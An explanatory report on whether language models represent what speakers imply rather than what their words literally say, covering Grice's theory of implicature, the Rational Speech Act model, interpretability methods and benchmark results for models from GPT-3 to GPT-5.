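# Whether Language Models Represent What Speakers Imply Rather Than What Their Words Say

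## What speakers imply and what it means for a model to represent it

People often mean something more than, or different from, what their words say. If someone is asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and replies "I wore gloves", almost any listener takes the reply as a no, though the words describe only what was on her hands. Linguists study such cases in pragmatics, the study of how context affects what an utterance conveys. The *literal meaning* of an utterance is what its words say by the conventions of the language. Its *implied meaning* is what the speaker intends the hearer to understand beyond or instead of the literal meaning. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses the gloves exchange to introduce one of the early tests of whether large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, can infer implied meaning.

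This question matters in practice because people talk to language models much as they talk to each other. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) sorts the hints that users give to AI systems into indirect requests for knowledge, indirect requests for guidance or action, and utterances that convey a feeling or a judgment. A user who types "the file won't open and the report is due at five" states two facts but wants help. A helpful answer alone does not show that the model represented the implied request, since it may have responded to little more than the word "file". Telling these possibilities apart requires an account of how people infer implied meaning from words, and some idea of what could count as a model doing the same.

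### Saying and implicating

Nearly all later work starts from the account that the philosopher H. P. Grice gave in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice imagines two people discussing a friend who has taken a job in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he thinks the friend is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, the speaker *said* only that the friend has not been to prison, but he may have *implicated* that the friend is the sort of person to give in to temptation. Grice coined the noun "implicature" for this. In this report, an implicature is a proposition that a speaker implies without saying it, and that the hearer works out from the words and the context.

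Even the literal meaning of what someone says depends on some context. To know what a speaker said with "He is in the grip of a vice", a hearer has to know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a workshop tool. So an experiment that shows only that a model uses context does not show that it works out an implied meaning.

Grice starts from the idea that conversation is normally a joint effort. His *Cooperative Principle* is that each participant should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He groups the maxims that fall under it into four categories. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Under Quality, they should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant", and Grice concedes that it hides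 problems he finds exceedingly difficult. Under Manner, speakers should avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief and orderly. Grice saw all of this as ordinary rational behaviour applied to talking. In the same way, someone who is helping to mend a car and hears that the job needs four screws should hand over four, not two or six.

Speakers often break the maxims, and they do so in several ways. A speaker who breaks one quietly is liable to mislead. She may openly opt out ("my lips are sealed"). She may also find that two maxims clash. For example, a man who answers "Somewhere in the South of France" when a friend needs an address gives too little information, probably because he lacks the evidence to be more exact, so he implicates that he does not know the town. Or she may *flout* a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the hearer has to look for a reason.

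The gloves reply is a milder case than any of these because it only seems to break a maxim. Grice sets out a general pattern for the hearer's reasoning, which applies here as follows.

1. She has said that she had gloves on at the time in question.
2. The question called for a yes or a no about fingerprints, and a remark about gloves is neither. Taken by itself it would offend against the maxim of Relation.
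3. Nothing suggests that she is refusing to answer, so the hearer goes on presuming that her remark contributes to the exchange.
4. Both of them know that gloves cover the fingertips, and that covered fingertips normally leave no prints.
5. The remark is relevant if she thinks that she left no prints. If she thought she had left some, there would be no point in bringing up the gloves.
6. She knows that the hearer can see this, and she has done nothing to stop him. So she implicates: no, I left none.

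Step 4 relies on a fact about the world that a dictionary entry for "glove" need not include. Step 2 depends on the question. If someone had asked her how she got through the nettles, the same answer would have implied that her hands weren't stung, and nothing about fingerprints.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, people usually recognise what a speaker means automatically and without effort, rather than by reciting such steps. Grice allowed that a hearer may grasp an implicature by intuition, provided that an argument could replace the intuition. By the same standard, a language model need not write out any reasoning to grasp that the answer is no. It is fairer to require that its conclusion depend on the same things as the argument, and change when the question or the background facts change.

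The example also shows a weakness in the theory, because people questioned about fingerprints are often suspects, and a suspect is not cooperating with the detective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defendant who is asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery and answers that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He implies that he was not in the bank, hoping to mislead the court, and everyone understands him even if nobody presumes goodwill. Implied meaning therefore depends on what the speaker wants the hearer to believe, which may be false. A model that infers "she left no prints", rather than "she means that she left none", also treats what she implied as true.

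### Cancellation as the mark of an implicature

A speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradicting what she said. "I wore gloves, but they tore" withdraws the implied no in this way. "I wore gloves, but my hands were bare the whole time" is a contradiction, because the second half denies the literal meaning of the first. Withdrawing an implicature is called *cancellation*, and whether it is possible is the most useful test for telling an implicature from the literal content of an utterance. Grice derives this possibility from his theory, since an implicature exists only on the presumption that the speaker is observing the Cooperative Principle, and a speaker can always opt out of the principle by adding a clause or by speaking in a setting that makes it clear she is opting out.

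The cancellation test has exceptions. Some words carry an implication as part of their meaning. In "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave," the word "therefore" commits the speaker to the idea that bravery follows from being English, and no added remark can cancel that commitment. Grice calls such implicatures conventional, as distinct from the conversational kind discussed here. Some conversational implicatures also resist cancellation. The Encyclopedia entry discusses a speaker who answers "Tom is 65" when asked whether Tom is 65 or blind. She implicates that Tom is one or the other, but because this follows logically from what she said, she cannot deny it without contradicting herself. Only a different context, such as a plain question about Tom's age, removes the implicature. Such cases are rare enough that experiments can still use cancellation as a test.

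### Scales, requests and figures of speech

The gloves implicature depends on one particular occasion, but other implicatures arise almost whenever people use a certain form of words. "Some students passed the exam" usually conveys that not all of them did. In this *scalar implicature*, the speaker chose a weaker word ("some") when a stronger one ("all") was available, so the hearer infers that the stronger one does not apply. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) distinguishes the implicature from the literal meaning, which is "at least one and possibly all". The literal meaning is hard to cancel, but the speaker can easily cancel "not all" by adding "indeed, all of them did".

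Even so, "some" does not always imply "not all". If Fred asks Gina whether she knows that all athletes smoke, and she answers "Some athletes smoke", the natural conclusion is that she does not know about the rest. The inference also depends on what the speaker could know. If a teacher has marked half the papers and reports that some students passed, listeners learn nothing about the other half. Goodman and Stuhlmuller (2013) show that facts about what a speaker could see can cancel the implicature.

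Scalar cases have also given Grice's followers the most trouble. In the usual derivation, the speaker could have used a stronger, more informative sentence, so she must believe that sentence is false. The same reasoning would prove that "Some athletes smoke" implicates "It is not the case that several athletes smoke", which hardly anyone would mean by it. Countless stronger sentences were available, and Grice's maxims alone do not determine which one the speaker implies is false. Competent speakers also know that "some" contrasts with "all".

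An *indirect request* is a request made by an utterance whose literal form is something else, such as a question or a remark. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), gives the stock example "Can you open the window?", which literally asks about an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that the form of words is conventionally a question, and the hearer infers that the speaker is making a request. Grice defined implicature as conveying a proposition by saying that something is the case, so a request made by asking a question is not strictly an implicature. He noted that his maxims, which he framed for the exchange of information, would have to stretch to cover talk that aims to direct what others do. "Implied meaning" is a wider term that covers both implicatures and indirect requests.

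In irony and metaphor, unlike all of these cases, the speaker does not mean what the words literally say. The woman with the gloves meant both that she wore gloves and that she left no prints, but a man who says "X is a fine friend" of someone who has just betrayed him to a business rival does not mean it. In Grice's account, the man flouts Quality so openly that he must be conveying a related proposition, and the most obviously related one is the contradictory of what he said. The contradictory of "You are the cream in my coffee" is a truism and not worth conveying, so the hearer looks for ways the person resembles cream. Grice adds that a speaker can combine metaphor and irony, so that the hearer first reaches "you are my pride and joy" and then "you are my bane".

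This part of the theory explains little, because an openly false statement shows the hearer that the speaker means something else but gives little help in working out what. When a truck driver stuck in a blizzard radios "The weather's lovely," he is probably being ironic, but the words could also be a metaphor for how he and his partner are getting along in the cab. The hearer has to use context to decide, so any test of irony needs to include enough context to make the intended meaning clear.

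Idioms look like metaphors but work differently. "Virus", used of a computer program, began as a metaphor that hearers had to work out, and with repeated use it became a second meaning of the word. "Go viral" changed in the same way, and speakers now learn its meaning as they learn any other vocabulary. Because hearers no longer have to work the meaning out, it is not a conversational implicature by Grice's criterion. A model that explains "go viral" correctly has therefore shown only that it knows English. Tests are hard to design because the border between convention and implicature is gradual. Speakers customarily use "some" to convey "not all", though the word's meaning does not dictate this, and "Can you…?" is so common as a request that a learner could memorize it. The less conventional the phrase, the stronger the evidence from a correct reading that the model worked out what the speaker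 implied.

### Putting numbers on an implicature

Grice's theory gives yes-or-no answers about what a speaker implies, but real listeners are more or less sure. The *rational speech act* model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, puts his idea in mathematical form. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents it as three layers, where each layer above the lowest models the one below it. Here, *m* is a possible state of the world, *u* is an utterance and P(*m*) is the probability of the state before anyone speaks. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the right-hand side for every option and rescales the results to add up to 1.

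Literal listener: L₀(*m* | *u*) ∝ P(*m*) if *u* is true in *m*, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: S₁(*u* | *m*) ∝ exp(α · [ln L₀(*m* | *u*) − cost(*u*)])

Pragmatic listener: L₁(*m* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *m*) · P(*m*)

The literal listener rules out the states in which the words are literally false. The speaker knows the true state and favours utterances that would lead the literal listener to it, weighing this against the effort of producing them. The number α, her rationality, sets how consistently she chooses the best utterance. The pragmatic listener infers the state by considering how likely such a speaker would be to choose these words in each one. Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's rule splits into factors for truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner.

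*The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) applies the model to "Alex ate some of the cookies". The smallest version has two states (Alex ate all of them, or some but not all), two utterances ("some" and "all"), a prior of 0.5 on each state, no costs, and α = 1. With these settings the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker chooses utterances in proportion to L₀.

"Some" is literally true in both states, so the literal listener who hears it still gives each a probability of 0.5. "All" is true only if Alex ate everything, so the literal listener who hears it is certain of that state. A speaker who knows that Alex ate everything chooses each word in proportion to the probability the literal listener would then give the truth, which is 1 for "all" and 0.5 for "some". She therefore says "all" two times in three and "some" one time in three. A speaker who knows that Alex left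 a few can truthfully say only "some", so she says it every time. The pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 that Alex left a few.

| What Alex ate | Literal listener, on hearing "some" | Chance that the speaker says "some" | Pragmatic listener, on hearing "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some but not all | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.25 |

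The rise from 0.5 to 0.75 is the implicature, and its size depends on the settings. With α = 2, the probability rises to 0.83. A strong prior can outweigh the implicature. Suppose the listener knows Alex and is 90% sure the jar is empty, while the speaker still assumes a literal listener who considers both possibilities equally likely. Hearing "some" raises the listener's probability of "not all" from 0.10 to 0.25, so he still thinks Alex probably ate everything. A listener can therefore draw the inference correctly and still give the "wrong" answer, while another can give the right answer because he already believed it.

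The choice of alternatives matters even more. If the speaker can also say "some but not all" at no utterance cost, she chooses "some" with probability one third in both states. The pragmatic listener's probability of "not all" then falls back to 0.5, and the implicature disappears. Giving the longer phrase an utterance cost of 1 raises that probability to about 0.63. This is another form of the problem with "several", and modellers usually settle it by hand. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) try to avoid it by having language models propose the alternatives. They found the models good at this, but less reliable at judgments that required linguistic theory.

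Another objection, from *Conversational Implicatures* (2025), is that the literal listener at the bottom layer has no clear place in Grice's scheme, and that a speaker who plans for one would suit only a language in which literal meaning was all there is. Degen replies that the literal listener is a dummy component that ties the calculation to what the words mean, and that nobody has to believe such listeners exist. The framework's better defence is its fit to data. Goodman and Frank's *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* reports an experiment in which participants spread a hundred dollars in bets over the objects a speaker might have meant, and their average bets correlated strongly with the model's predictions. That is evidence about people in small, tidy games, and nothing in the equations implies that a neural network goes through the same three layers.

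### Hidden states and the tools for studying them

Today's language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand numbers long. The lists then pass through a series of layers, commonly dozens. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position take in information from the positions before it, and a second component transforms the list at each position separately. The layer adds the results to the existing lists. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

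A *hidden state* is the list of numbers that the model holds for a token at a given layer. In the lowest layers, the hidden state for "gloves" is much the same in a crime story as in a gardening column. In higher layers, it can also carry information from the question about fingerprints, and an implied "no" might be represented there, if anywhere. Attention in these models draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so a later remark that cancels the implication, such as "but they tore", cannot change the hidden state for "gloves", only those for the tokens that follow it.

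Researchers have three main tools for examining hidden states. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and uses the sum to predict a property, such as whether a reply implies yes or no. If the probe succeeds on exchanges it was not trained on, the hidden state contains information about that property, but researchers need further controls to show that the probe is detecting implied meaning rather than wording.

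*Activation patching* tests how the model uses a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on "I wore gloves" and on "I forgot my gloves", copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes from no to yes.

In *steering*, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the model's hidden states while it generates text, to see whether its behaviour shifts accordingly. The direction might be the average difference between the hidden states for replies that imply no and those for replies that imply yes.

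### Three claims to keep apart

"The model understands what the speaker implied" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that the model's answers fit the implied meaning. A stronger claim is that its hidden states encode that meaning and not just the wording. The strongest is that this encoded meaning affects what the model does. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the gloves exchange shows how a weaker claim can be true without the next stronger one.

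A model may have read many crime stories in which gloves and fingerprints occur together mostly when there are no prints to find. Given the exchange, it answers "no", which fits, and its answers to many similar items might fit too. Yet its hidden states may hold only the association between the two words, and nothing about what this woman meant by her reply. If the model still answered "no" when the reply was changed to "I forgot my gloves", that would reveal the problem.

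Suppose that a second model passes that check, and that a probe finds "she means she left none" in its hidden states across many wordings. A detective pastes in the interview and asks the model to list the laboratory tests in order of urgency, taking the woman's account as true. The model puts dusting for her fingerprints first. The researcher patches in the hidden states from "I forgot my gloves", and the list does not change. The model's hidden states contained the implied meaning, but the model did not use it to rank the tests. The same model might well use those hidden states to answer correctly if asked directly whether she left prints, so the third claim can be true or false only of a particular task.

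## Testing whether a model's answers follow the implied meaning

The weakest of the three claims, that a model's answers fit what speakers imply, is the easiest to test. A researcher gives the model an exchange, asks what the speaker meant, and compares the answer with people's interpretation. The score depends a good deal on how she asks, so the question format has to be considered before any results.

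### Five ways to ask

The simplest format is yes/no resolution. Ruis and colleagues put the whole exchange into one sentence that ends in "yes" or "no". Filled in with the gloves exchange, one of their templates gives two versions:

> Esther asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and Juan responded "I wore gloves", which means no.
>
> Esther asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and Juan responded "I wore gloves", which means yes.

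The model passes if it gives the first version a higher probability than the second. As a multiple-choice item, the same exchange could look like this:

> Esther asks Juan whether he left fingerprints. He replies, "I wore gloves." What does he want her to understand?
>
> A. He left no fingerprints.
> B. He left some fingerprints.
> C. Only that he wore gloves.
> D. His hands get cold easily.

The yes/no item measures whether the model favours the correct answer of the two. Guessing earns half the marks on average, and the item can't detect a purely literal reading, since a model that takes the reply as a bare remark about clothing still has to pick yes or no. The multiple-choice item includes that reading as option C. However, option A states the implied meaning, so the item tests whether the model can recognise it, and silly wrong options make the item easy.

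A researcher can also ask the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it is that Juan means no. Ratings capture degrees of confidence, which matter for a word like "some" because an ideal listener may be only 75% sure that the speaker means "not all". But a model may use the scale differently from people, for example by giving 90 to everything plausible, so its ratings can differ from theirs even when it interprets the words the same way.

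Researchers can also test a model without asking it a question, by measuring the probability it assigns to each possible continuation. They usually report this as *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a token's probability given the text before it. This method works even for models that cannot follow instructions. However, it counts a model as correct whenever the right answer is more probable than the wrong one, even though the model might have written something else. Developers of closed models also often withhold the probabilities, which is why Ruis and colleagues had to judge GPT-4 by its written answers. And if the options are whole sentences, a sentence made of common words can score as more probable regardless of what the speaker implied.

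Kang (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs*, used both kinds of measure on the same 36 items, each with a short context, a remark and two interpretations. Scored by surprisal, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa preferred the intended interpretation on 44% and 56% of items, which is about chance. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered in words and scored 86% and 81%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the format, because GPT-Neo and RoBERTa are also much older and weaker models. However, their results on one type of item do point to a fault in the surprisal measure. These items used roundabout phrases such as "had the ability to paint the board", which Kang meant to imply that the person did not paint it. GPT-Neo and RoBERTa scored higher than people on these items but got all the matching literal items wrong, probably because they preferred one type of answer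 regardless of the remark.

In the last format, free explanation, the model describes in its own words what the speaker meant. This format is the closest to what an assistant does with a user's message, and the model has no listed answers to choose from. But a grader may give more credit to a fluent paragraph that mentions several possible intentions than to a blunt correct answer.

### What existing datasets cover

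Ma and colleagues reviewed 57 papers that offer material for testing how models handle language in context. They sort the phenomena into five groups. One is context and deixis, meaning words such as "here" and "tomorrow" that refer to different things depending on the situation. Another is implicature and presupposition. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, as "The Queen of England is bald" takes for granted that England has a queen. The other three are speech acts and intent recognition, the coherence of longer texts, and social matters such as politeness and power.

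Implied meaning, as used here, mostly covers implicature and speech acts. A model can do well on a broad "pragmatics benchmark" through other skills, such as working out what "here" refers to. Papers on implicature also test very different things, including indirect answers in dialogue, scalar adjectives, and the biased assumptions behind social media posts.

Only 11 of the 57 papers include a language other than English. Most of the datasets contain either text or speech, without the gestures and facial expressions that help people recognise sarcasm. They usually test only one or a few phenomena. Researchers mostly score the answers automatically against fixed labels. Ma and colleagues object that these scores leave out much of what people do with an utterance, and call for more human grading and more study of how models arrive at their answers.

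They also found that most datasets reuse earlier ones. For instance, a collection of dialogues that Elizabeth George and Radhika Mamidi published in 2020 supplied the items for the test by Ruis and colleagues, for a task in the large benchmark BIG-bench, and for at least two later reruns. A mislabelled item affects every study that uses it, and the longer the items circulate, the more likely a model has been trained on them.

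### Yes/no tests, from near chance to the human average

Ruis and colleagues first released their study in 2022 and later extended it to GPT-4. They tested models on 600 of the exchanges, using six differently worded templates. Their main finding was about the effect of training. A *base model* has only learned to predict text, while an *instruction-tuned* model has also been trained on requests paired with good responses. Without worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored between 51% and 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3, then one of the largest, scored 58%. A chatbot trained on conversations did no better, and neither did two models trained with one instruction per dataset.

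Most models trained on data with a separate instruction for each example did much better. ChatGPT and three of OpenAI's earlier models scored 71% or 72%, and GPT-4 scored 82%. Twenty people, five for each item, averaged 86%, and the best scored 92%. GPT-4 matched the human average when prompted to reason step by step before answering.

Ruis and colleagues concluded that this type of instruction tuning matters for understanding implied meaning. The evidence for a causal link was weak, because most of the successful models were proprietary and nobody outside the companies knew exactly how the models had been trained. The companies may also have used better data, larger models or training on human preferences.

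The claim about base models is now out of date. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reran the yes/no test on newer base models. The three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored between 71% and 76%. Qwen3-0.6B, a base model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, scored 64%. Models evidently can learn a fair amount about what replies imply from text prediction alone, given more and better text.

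Instruction-tuned models have caught up with the average person on this test. Korde and Resnik (2025) ran it on models from 2024 in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86%. Claude's score rose to 89% with five worked examples.

The title of their paper refers to what happened with another model, Cohere's Command R+. Three of the original templates began "Finish the following text:". With these, Command R+ scored between 0.8% and 1.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Korde and Resnik changed the instruction to "Finish the following text with yes or no:", and the scores rose to between 79% and 80%. With the original wording, the model had been completing the text in some other way, and the scoring program could find a yes or a no in at most 2.5% of its answers. The original scores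 for those templates therefore measured whether the model answered in the expected format. Ruis and colleagues had suspected a similar problem with an earlier Cohere model, whose score rose from 60% to 73% when given one solved example.

Korde and Resnik also read the items, which are dialogues from film scripts and practice papers for an English test. A model may well have seen these dialogues in training. Some labels also look wrong. In one item, a speaker asks whether the other has found a new school for the children, and the reply "We're still shopping around" is labeled as a yes. In another, "All the time, sir" answers a question about how often something happened, and Korde and Resnik see no implicature in it. With labels like these, a perfect reader would not score 100%, and a difference between 86% and 89% is weak evidence that one model understands implied meaning better than another.

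### What each stage of training adds

A yes/no test doesn't show whether a model can explain why someone chose an indirect reply. Yu and colleagues built a dataset called AltPrag to test this. Each item has a situation, an opening remark and two replies that say much the same thing in different ways. In one item, two colleagues leave work on a Friday and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The replies are "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" and "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes. The model has to write a paragraph explaining what the speaker intends by one reply and when someone would prefer it to the other.

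GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations. Three authors checked them, kept 650 of 1,298 items, and doubled that set by adding a copy of each item with the replies in swapped order. GPT-4.1 then graded each model's paragraph against the reference explanation on a ten-point scale and, in separate comparisons, picked the better of two paragraphs.

The models came in three versions: the base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example requests with good responses), and the fine-tuned model after preference tuning. In preference tuning, the developer shows the model pairs of responses and trains it to make the preferred one more likely. The developers publish all three versions, so the comparison avoids the secrecy that weakened the earlier study. The table gives the share of head-to-head comparisons that the later version won.

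| Model | Fine-tuned against base | Preference-tuned against fine-tuned | Preference-tuned against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 90% | 89% |

Preference tuning helped every model and produced nearly all of the gain for the two largest. Supervised fine-tuning was less reliable. The base version of OLMo-2-32B beat the fine-tuned version more often than not. On the ten-point scale, base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged around 6, and preference-tuned models generally reached 8 or more. The amount of training text also mattered. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.5, slightly above OLMo-2-7B, which is four times its size but was trained on only about 4 trillion.

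It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better understanding. Preference tuning teaches a model to write answers that readers like, so the judge, GPT-4.1, may have been choosing the better-written answer. Yu and colleagues compared its choices with those of two trained annotators on a sample and found substantial agreement, but polished writing can influence human graders too. The judge also had to give a reason for each win. The most common reason was that the winner identified the speaker's goal, and after preference tuning, awareness of social roles and politeness made up a larger share of the reasons. Running the yes/no items on all three versions would be a cleaner test, but the published rerun includes only base models.

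### When a statement is really a request

Indirect requests are a harder test than indirect answers because they don't follow a question that calls for a reply. For *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote 120 pairs of test items in Korean, a language in which speakers leave much to context. Each pair uses the same statement in two situations. In one item, a wife getting ready to go out asks her husband about the weather, and he says, "It's nice outside." In the other, a wife sees her husband lying on the sofa all weekend and says the same thing, meaning that they should go out. The model chooses from four labels for what the speaker is doing, such as "providing information" and "suggesting", and the choices always include both the direct and the indirect reading.

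The pairing makes the test much more informative than a single score, because a model that ignored the situation and labelled every statement "providing information" would do well on the direct items and fail the indirect ones. Most of the twelve models leaned that way. Excluding Claude 3 Opus, they scored on average about 32 points lower on indirect items than on direct ones. Mistral Medium, for example, got 88% of the direct items and 46% of the indirect ones. The 52 people who took the test got 75% of the direct items and 80% of the indirect ones. Several models scored higher than people on direct items, probably because they labelled almost every statement "providing information". Claude 3 Opus had a pattern similar to people's, with 69% on direct items and 75% on indirect ones.

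Statements that serve as requests or suggestions were hardest for people and for all but one of the models. People answered 72% of these correctly, Claude 3 Opus answered 63%, and no other model reached 40%. Statements that express praise or a complaint were easiest, but many used fixed expressions that a model can learn as vocabulary, such as calling tasty food "honey-flavoured".

Some of the official answers are doubtful. In one item, a restaurant employee tells customers queuing outside that the restaurant is sold out. The official answer is that she is suggesting they go elsewhere. That answer is probably wrong, because all 52 people and all twelve models chose "providing information" instead.

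Koo and colleagues also gave four of the models the same items as open questions, and human graders marked the replies. The models ranked in the same order, and their scores in the results table were 18 to 29 points higher, though the abstract gives a much lower figure for Claude. Part of the increase comes from the marking scheme, which gave a middling grade to replies that captured the literal meaning but missed the intention.

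This study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, the Claude 3 family, three Mistral models and four small open models, in versions from late 2023 to spring 2024. Their developers have since replaced nearly all of them several times. The 32-point gap describes that generation, and it is still useful mainly for showing why a test needs items in which the same words are meant literally.

### Comparing models with people who disagree

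All these studies count an answer as right if it matches a key. Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, object that people interpret implicatures in very different ways, and that comparing models with a single "correct" interpretation hides the variation researchers ought to explain. They wrote a new dataset with eight types of implicature, which has 708 items according to their talk *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models. Pragmatics or Theory of Mind?* (2026). The talk gives examples. Someone who asks what happened to the roast beef and hears that the dog is looking very happy will have little doubt that the dog ate it. "John and Jerry bought a piano" suggests that they bought one together, but a reader could reasonably be unsure. "The water is warm" may or may not imply that it isn't hot.

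Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models and 313 people on conditional sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50" usually implies that he gets nothing otherwise. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", which linguists call a biscuit conditional, implies that the pizza is there whether he is hungry or not. In the critical items, the if-clause was false. For example, Paul had not mown the lawn, and the question was whether, based on what the speaker, Mary, had said, it was true that he got the money. The expected answer was no for Paul's money and yes for the pizza.

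By strict logic, neither question can be answered, because a conditional with a false if-clause doesn't settle whether the rest is true. Twelve of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed close to this logic and so missed the expected answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answers on 11% of the ordinary conditionals and 3% of the biscuit ones. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B, read every conditional as "only if". Llama scored 97% on the ordinary type and 17% on the biscuit type, so its success probably came from applying the same reading to both. Neither reasoning training nor whether a model was open or closed predicted which models did well.

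Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle literal meaning well but mostly fail to infer the further meaning that people do. For the strongest models, the wording of the question could instead explain the result. "Based on what Mary says, is it true that…" sounds like a logic exercise, and a model trained heavily on such exercises may answer it as one, yet read Mary's sentence differently in a chat about chores. The experiment therefore does not show that these models cannot draw the inference.

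The human results also weaken the comparison. People gave the expected answer to ordinary conditionals more than 88% of the time, but to biscuit conditionals only 57%. If every biscuit item split people in this proportion, a model that reproduced the split exactly would score 57%, while a model that always gave the expected answer would score 100% but resemble people less. On the same assumption, and counting all unexpected answers as one, two people picked at random would agree on about 51% of items (0.57² + 0.43²). For items like these, it makes more sense to compare the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of people's.

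The objection has less force where people mostly agree. On Kang's items, 20 people averaged 92%, or about 91% without the three easy attention checks that the figure seems to include. GPT-4o-mini's 86% was not significantly lower, although with so few items and people the study could have missed a real difference. Discarding the items that divide people is not enough to solve the problem. Ruis and colleagues deliberately kept such items, and criticised the BIG-bench task for removing them, because ambiguity is part of what makes implicature worth testing. Lombardi and Lenci's talk *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models* (2025) describes combining multiple choice, probability scores and open answers on the same items and comparing all three with human judgments.

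### Prompts that explain the theory

A reminder might help a model that can work out implied meanings but does not always do so. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) gave models a short summary of a linguistic theory and told them to reason accordingly before answering. One summary described Grice's maxims. The other described Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's Relevance Theory, which holds that hearers expect an utterance to be worth the effort of understanding it and settle on an interpretation that meets this expectation. The 520 multiple-choice test items came from an existing dataset, PragMega, and covered polite deceit, indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims and metaphor.

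Explaining Grice's theory in the prompt raised the accuracy of every model tested. The gains ranged from 3.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 9.6 for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, over the better of two plain prompts, one asking only for the answer and the other for step-by-step reasoning. With this prompt, GPT-4o scored above humans. Explaining Relevance Theory helped nearly as much in most models. Naming a theory without explaining it added one to three points in the larger models, which suggests that they could already recall enough of it. The gains were largest on irony.

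Longer prompts did not in general produce higher scores, so the extra text alone is unlikely to explain the benefit. But a summary of Grice includes the hint that speakers often mean something other than what they say, and a model could score higher simply by avoiding the literal option. Testing the prompt on items in which people mean exactly what they say, like the direct half of the Korean set, would show whether it improves models' interpretation or just makes them avoid literal answers. Sato and colleagues used GPT-4o and smaller models, and the benefit may not carry over to stronger ones.

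A later study suggests that it shrinks. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, wrote prompts that led the model through the literal question, the evidence in the situation and the speaker's intention, and warned it not to read in too much or assume hostility. The best prompt raised GPT-5 Nano's score from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 Mini's from 71% to 81%. Larger models' scores hardly changed. Nano's starting score was lower than the 45% it got on a harder subset of the same items, so with the plain prompt it may have misunderstood the task as well as the speakers.

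### The strongest models tested in 2026

Arai and Ren's dataset, DRInQ, pairs the same question with different situations. In one, a timid guest says "Don't you feel cold?" to a host sitting by an open window. The options for what the guest means are that the host should close the window, that the host should put on a jacket, that the host did something cruel, that the guest is offering to turn on the heater, and that the guest just wants to know whether the host is cold. Each wrong option would suit the question in some other situation, so the question's wording alone doesn't reveal the right answer. GPT-4o generated the situations and options, but the right answer is the one that at least four of five human annotators chose.

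On the 400 hardest items, OpenAI's o3 came first with 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 with 64% and GPT-5 with 62%. People averaged 88%. Asking the models to explain themselves before answering made almost no difference.

The gap of about 20 points is probably larger than it would be in ordinary conversation. Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because models had disagreed with the annotators on them, and even GPT-4o reached 82% on the full set of 819 items. If the human average comes from the same annotators, it also could not have fallen below 80%, because at least four in five of them agreed on every item.

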